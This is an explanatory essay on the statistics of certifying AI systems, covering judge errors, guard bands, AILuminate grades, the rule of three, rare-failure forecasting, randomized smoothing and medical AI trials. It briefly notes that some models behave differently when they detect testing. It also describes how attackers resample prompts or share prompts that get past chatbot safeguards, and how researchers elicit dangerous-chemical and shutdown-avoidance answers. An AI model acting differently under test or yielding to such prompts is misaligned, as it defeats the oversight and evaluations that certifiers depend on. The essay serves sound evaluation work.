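true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test since Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. If the eight failures in the original example were cases the judge had flagged, the corrected rate would be (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.795, or about 0.4 per cent. That is lower than the uncorrected 0.8 per cent, but the upper limit is still about 1.2 per cent.

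The correction also needs accurate values of m and f. To estimate f, people have to check a sample of harmless answers by hand. After 1,000 checks, an estimate of 0.5 per cent has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. The chatbot's corrected rate is 0.63 per cent if f is really 0.3 per cent, but 0.13 per cent if f is 0.7 per cent.

False alarms are especially serious when the pass mark is low. With this judge, a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer would get five flags on average and would break the four-failure rule 56 per cent of the time. A person can easily reread a dozen flagged answers and throw out the mistakes. Harmful answers that the judge missed are harder to find, since there are two among nearly a thousand that it approved.

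Certifiers should also be careful with claims that a judge "agrees with humans 99 per cent of the time". When only 1 per cent of answers are harmful, a judge that called everything harmless would agree with an accurate human on 99 per cent of them. Statisticians therefore prefer measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

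A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. At a true rate of 1 per cent, the judge in the example agrees with the correct verdict 99.3 per cent of the time but has a kappa of only about 0.69. Real judges can do worse. Caban describes a study of agents that use tools, in which two humans agreed with each other at 0.84. A single AI judge reached 0.57 against the humans, a panel of three reached 0.43, and simple text matching reached 0.05.

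The International Network's guide recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For rare harms, that sample would need to be very large. If 1% of answers are harmful, 500 randomly chosen answers would contain only about five harmful ones. It makes sense for testers to add extra harmful answers to estimate the miss rate, and to estimate the false-alarm rate separately.

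### Guidance from NIST

The main guidance on these problems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced on 30 January 2026. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose, how to run it, and how to analyse and report the results. According to the Princeton comment, it includes advice to allow for variation from both the model's random choices and the selection of test items, and a warning that changes in prompt format may shift results in ways that the statistics leave out. The Princeton researchers mainly objected that the draft treats repeated runs as a trade-off between cost and precision. They wanted consistency reported as a property in its own right, because an agent that always fails the same tasks is much easier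 to manage than one that fails different tasks each time. The International Network's guide still cited the draft version of AI 800-2 in July.

The companion report, NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without good evidence that they differ in general. A certificate that a system passed a particular test needs only benchmark accuracy, but a label needs generalized accuracy because buyers will ask the system other questions.

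NIST tried a method from other fields, the generalized linear mixed model, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method estimates each model's underlying ability and each question's difficulty together. It gave narrower margins of error than simple averages but required more assumptions. It also separated differences between questions from inconsistency in repeated answers to the same question. The models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to each table question were fairly consistent from run to run and their answers to the fallacy questions less so, a difference the average doesn't show.

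NIST has since moved on to other kinds of test. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, helps organisations build assessments around their own needs. That suits a company choosing a product for itself, but two companies' custom assessments may not be comparable, which is a problem for anyone who wants a common label. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the latest draft on 24 November. The draft concerns uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI, and is open for comment until 22 February.

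### Guard bands and the two risks

Inspectors of machine parts and petrol pumps have long had to judge items close to a limit with imperfect instruments. Their standard guide is JCGM 106, *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology published in 2012 (metrology is the science of measurement). It separates two limits that AI pass marks usually combine. The tolerance limit applies to the true value, and the acceptance limit applies to the measured value. The gap between them is the guard band. In the chatbot example, the tolerance limit is 1 per cent. Accepting at most four failures sets the acceptance limit at 0.4 per cent, so the guard band is 0.6 percentage points.

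The guide also names the consumer's risk, that a bad product passes, and the producer's risk, that a good one fails. Widening the guard band lowers the consumer's risk and raises the producer's. The following figures are for 1,000 independent prompts and a perfect judge.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of passing if 10 failures are allowed | Chance of passing if 4 failures are allowed |
|---|---|---|
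| 0.2% | almost 100% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 44% |
| 0.8% | 82% | 10% |
| 1.0% | 58% | 3% |
| 1.2% | 35% | 1% |
| 1.5% | 12% | less than 0.1% |

Without a guard band, a chatbot with a true failure rate 20 per cent above the standard's limit passes about a third of the time. With the guard band, it almost never passes, but a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, is rejected more often than it passes. Using more prompts reduces both risks. With 5,000 prompts, the certifier could allow 38 failures (0.76 per cent) with the same confidence, and the chatbot with the 0.5 per cent failure rate would pass about 99 per cent of the time.

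The share of labelled products that are bad depends on who applies. Suppose 100 chatbots take the 1,000-prompt test without a guard band, and each has a true rate of either 0.5 or 1.5 per cent. If ten of them are bad, about 1 per cent of those that pass will be bad, but if 90 are bad, about half will be. A certifier that knows nothing about the applicants can't tell which situation it is in.

No statistical rule can set the width of the guard band, because somebody has to decide which mistake is worse. The no-guard-band column may be good enough for a chatbot that tells jokes, but surely not for one that talks to suicidal teenagers. JCGM 106 also allows a guard band on the other side of the limit, so that only clearly bad products fail, which might suit a regulator deciding whether to ban a product.

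### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, the chatbot benchmark introduced earlier, is a good test of these ideas. MLCommons defines its grades as follows:

| Grade | Rate of answers that break the benchmark's rules |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's rate |
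| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1 per cent of answers |

The reference is a composite of the two safest "accessible" systems on the benchmark. MLCommons defines "accessible" as downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, so an unchanged chatbot could drop from "Very Good" to "Good" if a safer pair of small models replaced the old reference.

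In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), MLCommons acknowledged that the tests have significant uncertainty because models' answers vary. But the grade definitions include no guard band. A chatbot at 0.49 times the reference rate is graded "Very Good" and one at 0.51 times is graded "Good", although MLCommons says higher and lower grades indicate significantly different levels of safety.

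KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* puts the number of prompts at over 24,000. None of the models saw them in advance, which helps against contamination. Suppose, generously, that 24,000 independent prompts count towards the grade, with 2,000 in each of the 12 hazard categories. In an invented result, the reference system breaks the rules 480 times and a chatbot 216 times. The ratio of 0.45 earns a "Very Good", but its 95 per cent range, about 0.38 to 0.53, crosses the grade boundary. In a single category, with 40 violations by the reference and 18 by the chatbot, the range is 0.26 to 0.78. Comparing the systems prompt by prompt, as Miller recommends, would narrow these ranges if both tended to fail on the same prompts, but related prompts would widen them.

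So a large test can easily separate "Poor" from "Very Good", but it cannot settle close calls, especially within categories. "Excellent" is harder still to confirm, because testers can be 95 per cent confident that a chatbot's violation rate is below 0.1 per cent only if they find at most 15 violations in 24,000 answers. In a single category, even finding no violations in 2,000 prompts would not be enough, because failures that rare may not appear in a sample of that size.

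Judge errors push grades towards the middle. Suppose that AILuminate's judge made the same mistakes as the one in the earlier example, and that the reference's true rate was 2 per cent. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.8 per cent has a true ratio of 0.4 and should get a "Very Good", but its measured ratio would be 0.54 and its grade "Good". One with a true rate of 6.2 per cent should get a "Poor" but would get a "Fair". No chatbot could earn an "Excellent", because false alarms alone would make up 0.5 per cent of the answers. AILuminate's real judge may well be better, but a buyer would still need its miss and false-alarm rates to know how much to trust a grade.

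### Errors that multiply in tests of agents

Agent tests often have more stages than this. One AI model may write the tasks, a second may play the customer, and a third may mark the result. In the August 2026 paper mentioned above, Caban proposed a simple model of how errors at these stages combine:

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is the validity of the tasks, V₂ is how closely the simulated users match real ones, and V₃ is how well the marking agrees with an independent standard. Each runs from 0 to 1. If the three stages lose 30, 20 and 25 per cent of the valid signal, at most 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75) is left.

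Caban used published studies to estimate the first two figures for four well-known benchmarks. τ-bench appears twice because its simulated customers matched real speakers of Standard American English better than they matched speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Benchmark | Tasks (V₁) | Simulated users (V₂) | Marking (V₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, Standard American English | 0.62 | 0.88 | Undefined |
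| τ-bench, African American Vernacular English | 0.62 | 0.80 | Undefined |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 0.72 | 1.00 | Undefined |
| SWE-bench (fixing software) | 0.59 | 1.00 | Undefined |
| WebArena (using websites) | 0.97 | 1.00 | Not published |

The last column is the most striking. Three of the benchmarks mark the work with a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests. A fixed rule always gives the same work the same mark, so measures of agreement between markers don't apply. The mark can still be wrong every time, as with the "Paris" rule. WebArena uses an AI judge for some tasks, but Caban found no published comparison of that judge with humans. Caban therefore gave no total for any of the benchmarks.

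The formula is better treated as a warning than as a measurement. Caban calls it a heuristic, and it assumes that the stages fail independently. Its inputs are also rough. The 0.62 for τ-bench comes from the airline tasks, while the figures for simulated users come from the retail tasks. Several V₁ values rest on faults that the original auditors classed as marking errors. Errors in a score can also cancel out, as when a test's tasks are too easy and its judge is too strict, but a product of three fractions cannot account for this.

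Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluation is better supported. Caban and three AI models independently recorded which measure of agreement, if any, each paper reported. They found that 26 papers reported no measure that corrected for chance, and the four coders agreed well on this (0.83). Caban also judged that 80 per cent of the papers used a missing, unsuitable or incomplete measure, but here agreement was only about 0.55 and the coders' figures ranged from 61 to 84 per cent. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate different failures, so neither figure describes the whole field. Of the quotations that the AI coders gave as evidence, 8 to 10 per cent did not appear in the papers.

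Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a product gets a certificate, and 0.70 for other safety scoring. The judge in the chatbot example would fall below both, even though it is right 99.3 per cent of the time. Human experts can fall much further below. In one study that Caban cites, three certified psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health, and their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. In such cases, Caban advises keeping the threshold and defining the property better, since a certifier can hardly set a pass mark for something that three psychiatrists can't recognise consistently.

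## Testing for rare failures

Some failures are so serious that even a rate of 0.1 per cent would be far too high. If a chatbot gave usable instructions for a nerve agent in one conversation in a million, a test of 24,000 typical conversations, about as many as AILuminate has prompts, would have only a 2.4 per cent chance of catching it. The test would usually find no failures, and a certifier could truthfully print that on a label.

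### The rule of three

If a system fails at a true rate p, it gets through one trial safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to one in 20 gives the 95 per cent upper limit, as before:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. The paper gives the rule for series of more than 30 patients, but it is already close at 30, where it sets a limit of 10 per cent and the exact figure is 9.5 per cent. A surgeon with no complications in 30 operations might therefore still harm one patient in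 ten.

Now suppose that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day.

| Failure-free trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 24,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 12,500 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The last column shows how many failures a day could still occur after a clean result, though the true number could be zero. To promise fewer than 100 such failures a day, a company needs about three million trials without one.

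Marking three million trials is harder than running them. The chatbot in the example handles that many conversations every 43 minutes, but the imperfect AI judge from the earlier examples would wrongly flag about 15,000 harmless answers, which people would have to reread. The judge would also miss a fifth of the harmful answers, so the certifier would need 3.75 million clean trials instead of three million.

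### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants met this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure, and that failure would give them only a very rough estimate of the rate.

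Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, which is to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

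Butler and Finelli did find an exception. A system that receives one input a day but can process it in a tenth of a second would need only about 16 months of testing. Chatbots share some of this advantage because a company can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

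A clean record is also a weaker guide to the future than most people would guess. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 9 per cent chance of running another 10,000. The same formula works for conversations. If the chatbot has completed three million test conversations without a failure, there is a 50 per cent chance that its first failure will come within the next three million, or within 43 minutes of its launch.

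An observer with good reasons to trust the program before testing can be more optimistic, but nearly all of that confidence has to come from those reasons rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000. That person must more or less believe the program will last a million hours before the test begins. A developer's good record doesn't justify so much confidence. If a company's methods have succeeded on all of its n previous products, and nothing else is known about them, the chance of success on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92 per cent after ten successes. This is a problem for anyone who treats a certificate of good management as evidence that a product almost never fails.

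Repairs make testing even harder, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident in a fix except another long run without failure. A vendor that fixes what the testers found, as vendors do under AIUC-1, can't simply add the failure-free trials from before the fix to those from after it.

The best-known modern version of the argument is about driverless cars. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Their formula is the one behind the rule of three, with R for the probability of getting through a mile safely and C for the level of confidence:

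n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take much longer, because researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that those rates are no higher either.

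By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's distance. It drove those miles with cars already in service, so the evidence came after the decision to deploy them, which it was supposed to inform. Human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, would be expected to have about three deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of the standard.

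The evidence on more common harms is much stronger. Waymo reports that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. An outside study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. For crashes of all kinds, the results ranged from 76 per cent fewer than humans in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). That is a good reason not to apply the figures to country roads, but it doesn't weaken them for Phoenix.

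Testers of chatbots could copy the approach by measuring a related but more common failure than the harm they fear, such as answers that give away part of a dangerous recipe. This helps only if systems that give away fewer partial recipes also give away fewer complete ones, which testers would have to check.

### Why AI systems strain the rule

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and match the conditions of real use, and that the failure rate stays constant. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI systems.

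A team that needs three million test conversations will probably have a computer reword, say, 30,000 requests 100 times each, rather than write them all by hand. If the wordings are as closely related as in the earlier example, a test with no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million.

The conditions of use are also hard to reproduce. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to the other. A chatbot's users may be office workers in the morning and lonely teenagers at night. Records of past conversations are probably the best source of realistic prompts, but they can't include uses that people haven't invented yet. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

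The biggest difference from aircraft is that some users want the AI system to fail. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time, then by the rule of three, an attacker who sends it 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one. A tester who tried the same prompt once would have had a 99 per cent chance of recording a safe answer.

Attackers can also share what they find. Suppose a peculiar prompt always gets past the chatbot's safeguards, but only one ordinary conversation in a billion would contain it. Even 300 million random trials would probably miss it. If somebody then posts it online and people use it 10,000 times a day, the chatbot will fail in one conversation in 10,000, although the model has not changed.

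Certifiers therefore employ red teams to look for the worst inputs instead of typical ones. This is sensible, but the results don't fit the formula. If skilled attackers try 3,000 prompts and none succeeds, the limit of one in 1,000 applies at best to the kind of prompts those attackers write, and another attacker may think of a more effective kind.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures loses a lot of information. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and a prompt that never does will both look safe in a single trial. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, measured this difference and used it to predict failures that had not yet happened.

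They call the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of prompts, typically between 100 and 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
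4. Extend the line to a much larger n, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as the highest floods and the strongest winds. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues argue that one of these shapes, the Gumbel distribution, suits these scores.

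An invented example shows what the line implies. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 1 per cent have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the worst 0.1 per cent have at least one in 10,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it falls by another third each time the share of prompts becomes ten times smaller.

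| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Running each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have found no failures. The forecast is that at least one of a million users will happen to send a prompt that triggers a failure about one time in 15.

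The main trial used requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. An AI model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers used small samples of these to forecast how bad the worst prompt would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250.

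For a safety label, the direction of the errors matters more than their size. Jones and colleagues point out that forecasts that are too low give developers a false sense of security. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, because a computer can read that probability directly from the model. But a chatbot could word the same recipe in many other ways. A smaller but more realistic test sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a telltale word anywhere in them. Its forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but it took at least a million answers, which is approaching the number needed to count failures directly. The method takes much less computation if the certifier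 can see the model's internal probabilities, which an outside certifier often can't.

The team also tried the method on ordinary use, where nobody is attacking the model. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those businesses give a model, such as telling it to act as a medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of its highest chance of picking the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the test sample had pushed that chance above 50 per cent, which is when a developer would need a forecast.

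Nobody has checked such forecasts at the scale of a real product. The experiments used models from 2024 and tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test sample, but the imaginary chatbot has 100,000 times as many conversations in a day as there are prompts in a 1,000-prompt test. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so they don't cover attackers who learn from each failure and adjust.

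A more direct approach is to have a computer search for the prompts most likely to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues note that such searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place. A certifier should use both searches and forecasts, and withhold a label if a forecast is alarming. It should give less weight to a reassuring forecast, since about a third of the forecasts in the main trial were too low.

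### What a mathematical proof guarantees

A proof can cover every input in a defined set, including those an attacker would choose. The leading example concerns image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. An attacker can often make a classifier give a different answer by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Many defences seemed to work until somebody devised a stronger attack.

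Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offered a guarantee instead. Their method makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose that the winning answer has at least a probability p₁ of coming up on a noisy copy, and that every other answer has at most a probability p₂. Then no change to the picture smaller than the following "certified radius" can alter the result:

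R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99 per cent of the noisy copies as a stop sign, the radius is 1.16. At 80 per cent, the radius is 0.42.

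The proof works because a small change to the picture barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the vote can't shift much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier with the observed vote shares would lose the most votes, and showed that even this one would keep its winning answer within the radius. They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

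Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a large network, so the researchers estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Even if all n copies get the same answer, p₁ might be slightly below 1. At the researchers' chosen confidence of 99.9 per cent, the zero-failure formula then gives a lower limit for p₁ of 0.001 to the power 1/n. With 100,000 copies, this limits the radius to about 3.8 times σ. Unlike in chatbot testing, the trials are independent and come from the right distribution, because a computer generates the noise.

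Their results on ImageNet were as follows.

| Radius | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and certified to this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

These distances are small. A radius of 1 covers a change of 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixels, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Putting a black sticker over 1,000 white pixels is a change of about 32, ten times the largest radius in the table, and rotating or relighting the picture can easily be a large change too. The guarantee also applies only to the whole voting procedure. If a company sells the underlying classifier without the noise and the vote, perhaps because they slow it down, the guarantee doesn't cover that product.

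More importantly, the certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right. If the classifier mistakes a wolf for a husky in 99 per cent of the noisy copies, the wrong answer gets the same radius of 1.16 as a correct one. The researchers could report how often certified answers were correct only because they already knew what the ImageNet pictures showed. Nobody knows this in advance for a new photograph, so a certificate issued in use shows only that the answer is stable. Attackers can exploit this. In 2020, Amin Ghiasi and colleagues altered pictures so that they received both a wrong label and a strong certificate.

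Researchers often summarize a classifier by its average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues against this practice. The radius grows rapidly as p₁ approaches 1, so a developer can raise the average by doing even better on easy images while hard ones stay unprotected. Input size is another concern. Cohen and colleagues argued that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise and can therefore have larger radii, but *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) treats high-dimensional inputs as a problem that still needs a remedy.

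In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce the number of mistakes in proofs, but noted that a proof would still be about a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which might not match the world. For pictures, "a small change in the pixels" is a reasonable description of one kind of attack, but it's much harder to find such a description for chatbots. "Can I take this with alcohol?" and "Can't I take this with alcohol?" differ by two characters and should get the same advice. "Can I take this with food?" differs from the first question by one word and may need the opposite advice, so a chatbot certified never to change its answer when one word changes would be dangerous.

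## Systems with one fixed task

Some AI systems do only one job, and a test can be a good guide to how well they will do it in real use. It works best under four conditions:

1. The task is fixed, so the system gets the same kind of input and gives the same kind of answer every time.
2. People agree on what the correct answer is and can find it out.
3. The test cases come from the people or situations that the system will meet.
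4. Somebody checks afterwards what actually happened.

Medicine and weather forecasting have the best examples, and medicine also has a well-documented failure.

### Detecting eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, and gives a result without a doctor reading the images. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy, at 10 US primary care sites.

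The trial was close to ordinary use. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and specialists in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the system's answers. The developer paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the developer away from it until the data were final.

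Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR caught 173 of them. After a statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it catches) was 87.2 per cent. Its specificity (the share of people without the disease that it correctly clears) was 90.7 per cent. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33, 34 and 73 per cent against the same grading standard.

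Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded a target of 85 per cent sensitivity. Its measured sensitivity was above the target, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true sensitivity could be below 85 per cent. The formal test was easier to pass because it only had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75 per cent.

Some people also got no usable result. Forty had no completed expert grading, and the system's sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent if it had been wrong about all of them. The system rejected the photographs of another 33 people because their quality was too poor, and ten of those people had the disease.

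An almost identical system had scored 97 per cent in the laboratory. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, the score was lower in the clinical trial because the experts saw more of the retina and had better photographs than the clinic staff could take, and because the patients were less selected. A label based on the laboratory result would have implied that the system misses 3 cases in 100, but in clinics it missed 13.

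The chance that a patient with a positive result has the disease depends on how common the disease is among the people tested, as well as on the system's sensitivity and specificity. In the trial, 73 per cent of the people the system flagged had the disease. In a clinic where only 5 per cent of patients have it, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct in just 33 per cent of the cases it flagged. The trial had unusually many cases, partly because the researchers recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes midway through.

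A justified label for IDx-DR would therefore need several sentences:

- It is for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.
- Trained clinic staff must use the camera from the trial, a Topcon NW400.
- The system catches about 87 per cent of cases that are more than mild (range 82 to 91) and correctly clears about 91 per cent of people without them. It gives no answer for about 4 per cent of people.
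- No clinician needs to read the photographs, but an eye specialist should examine anyone the system flags.
- A clear result does not rule out glaucoma or other eye diseases.

The camera belongs on that list because a different one can change the result. The developer's later version uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. The company tested this version in a new study at eight sites, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, instead of relying on the old figures. The developer of a rival system has also run three clinical trials, with more than 1,200 patients in total, which Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

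### Breast cancer screening

The retinopathy trial compared the system with experts on the day and did not follow the patients afterwards. Breast screening allows a stronger check, because some of the cancers it misses turn up later as what doctors call interval cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, the software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

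| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Sensitivity here means the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It could therefore rise without benefiting any woman if the AI found many slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble. The improvement held for invasive cancers and did not depend on age or breast density, which is reassuring.

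The interval cancers are stronger evidence, but there were only about 80 to 90 in each group. The rate with AI was 12 per cent lower, with an uncertainty range from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, so the trial narrowly passed. It provides good evidence that AI support is not much worse than screening without it at preventing interval cancers, but no firm evidence that it is better.

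In Swedish screening, radiologists and software together detected 80.5 per cent of breast cancers, so a label should not claim that the software alone does so. The label would have to name the screening population and the scanners, and explain that at least one radiologist still reads every scan. Results may differ in other countries. England is starting its own trial, which is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

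### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasts are even easier to check, because the storm's actual path is known within days. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) explain in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that the US National Hurricane Center writes a report on each storm and every year scores its own forecasts and those of the computer models. The main measure for path forecasts is track error, the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions.

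The National Hurricane Center found that its official forecasts for the 2025 season were generally more accurate than most other models, but that Google DeepMind's AI model was slightly better at short range. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the AI model was ahead of the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Google DeepMind claims in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that its forecasts can give an extra day of warning. Outsiders can check this sort of claim against public records, which they can rarely do for claims about AI products.

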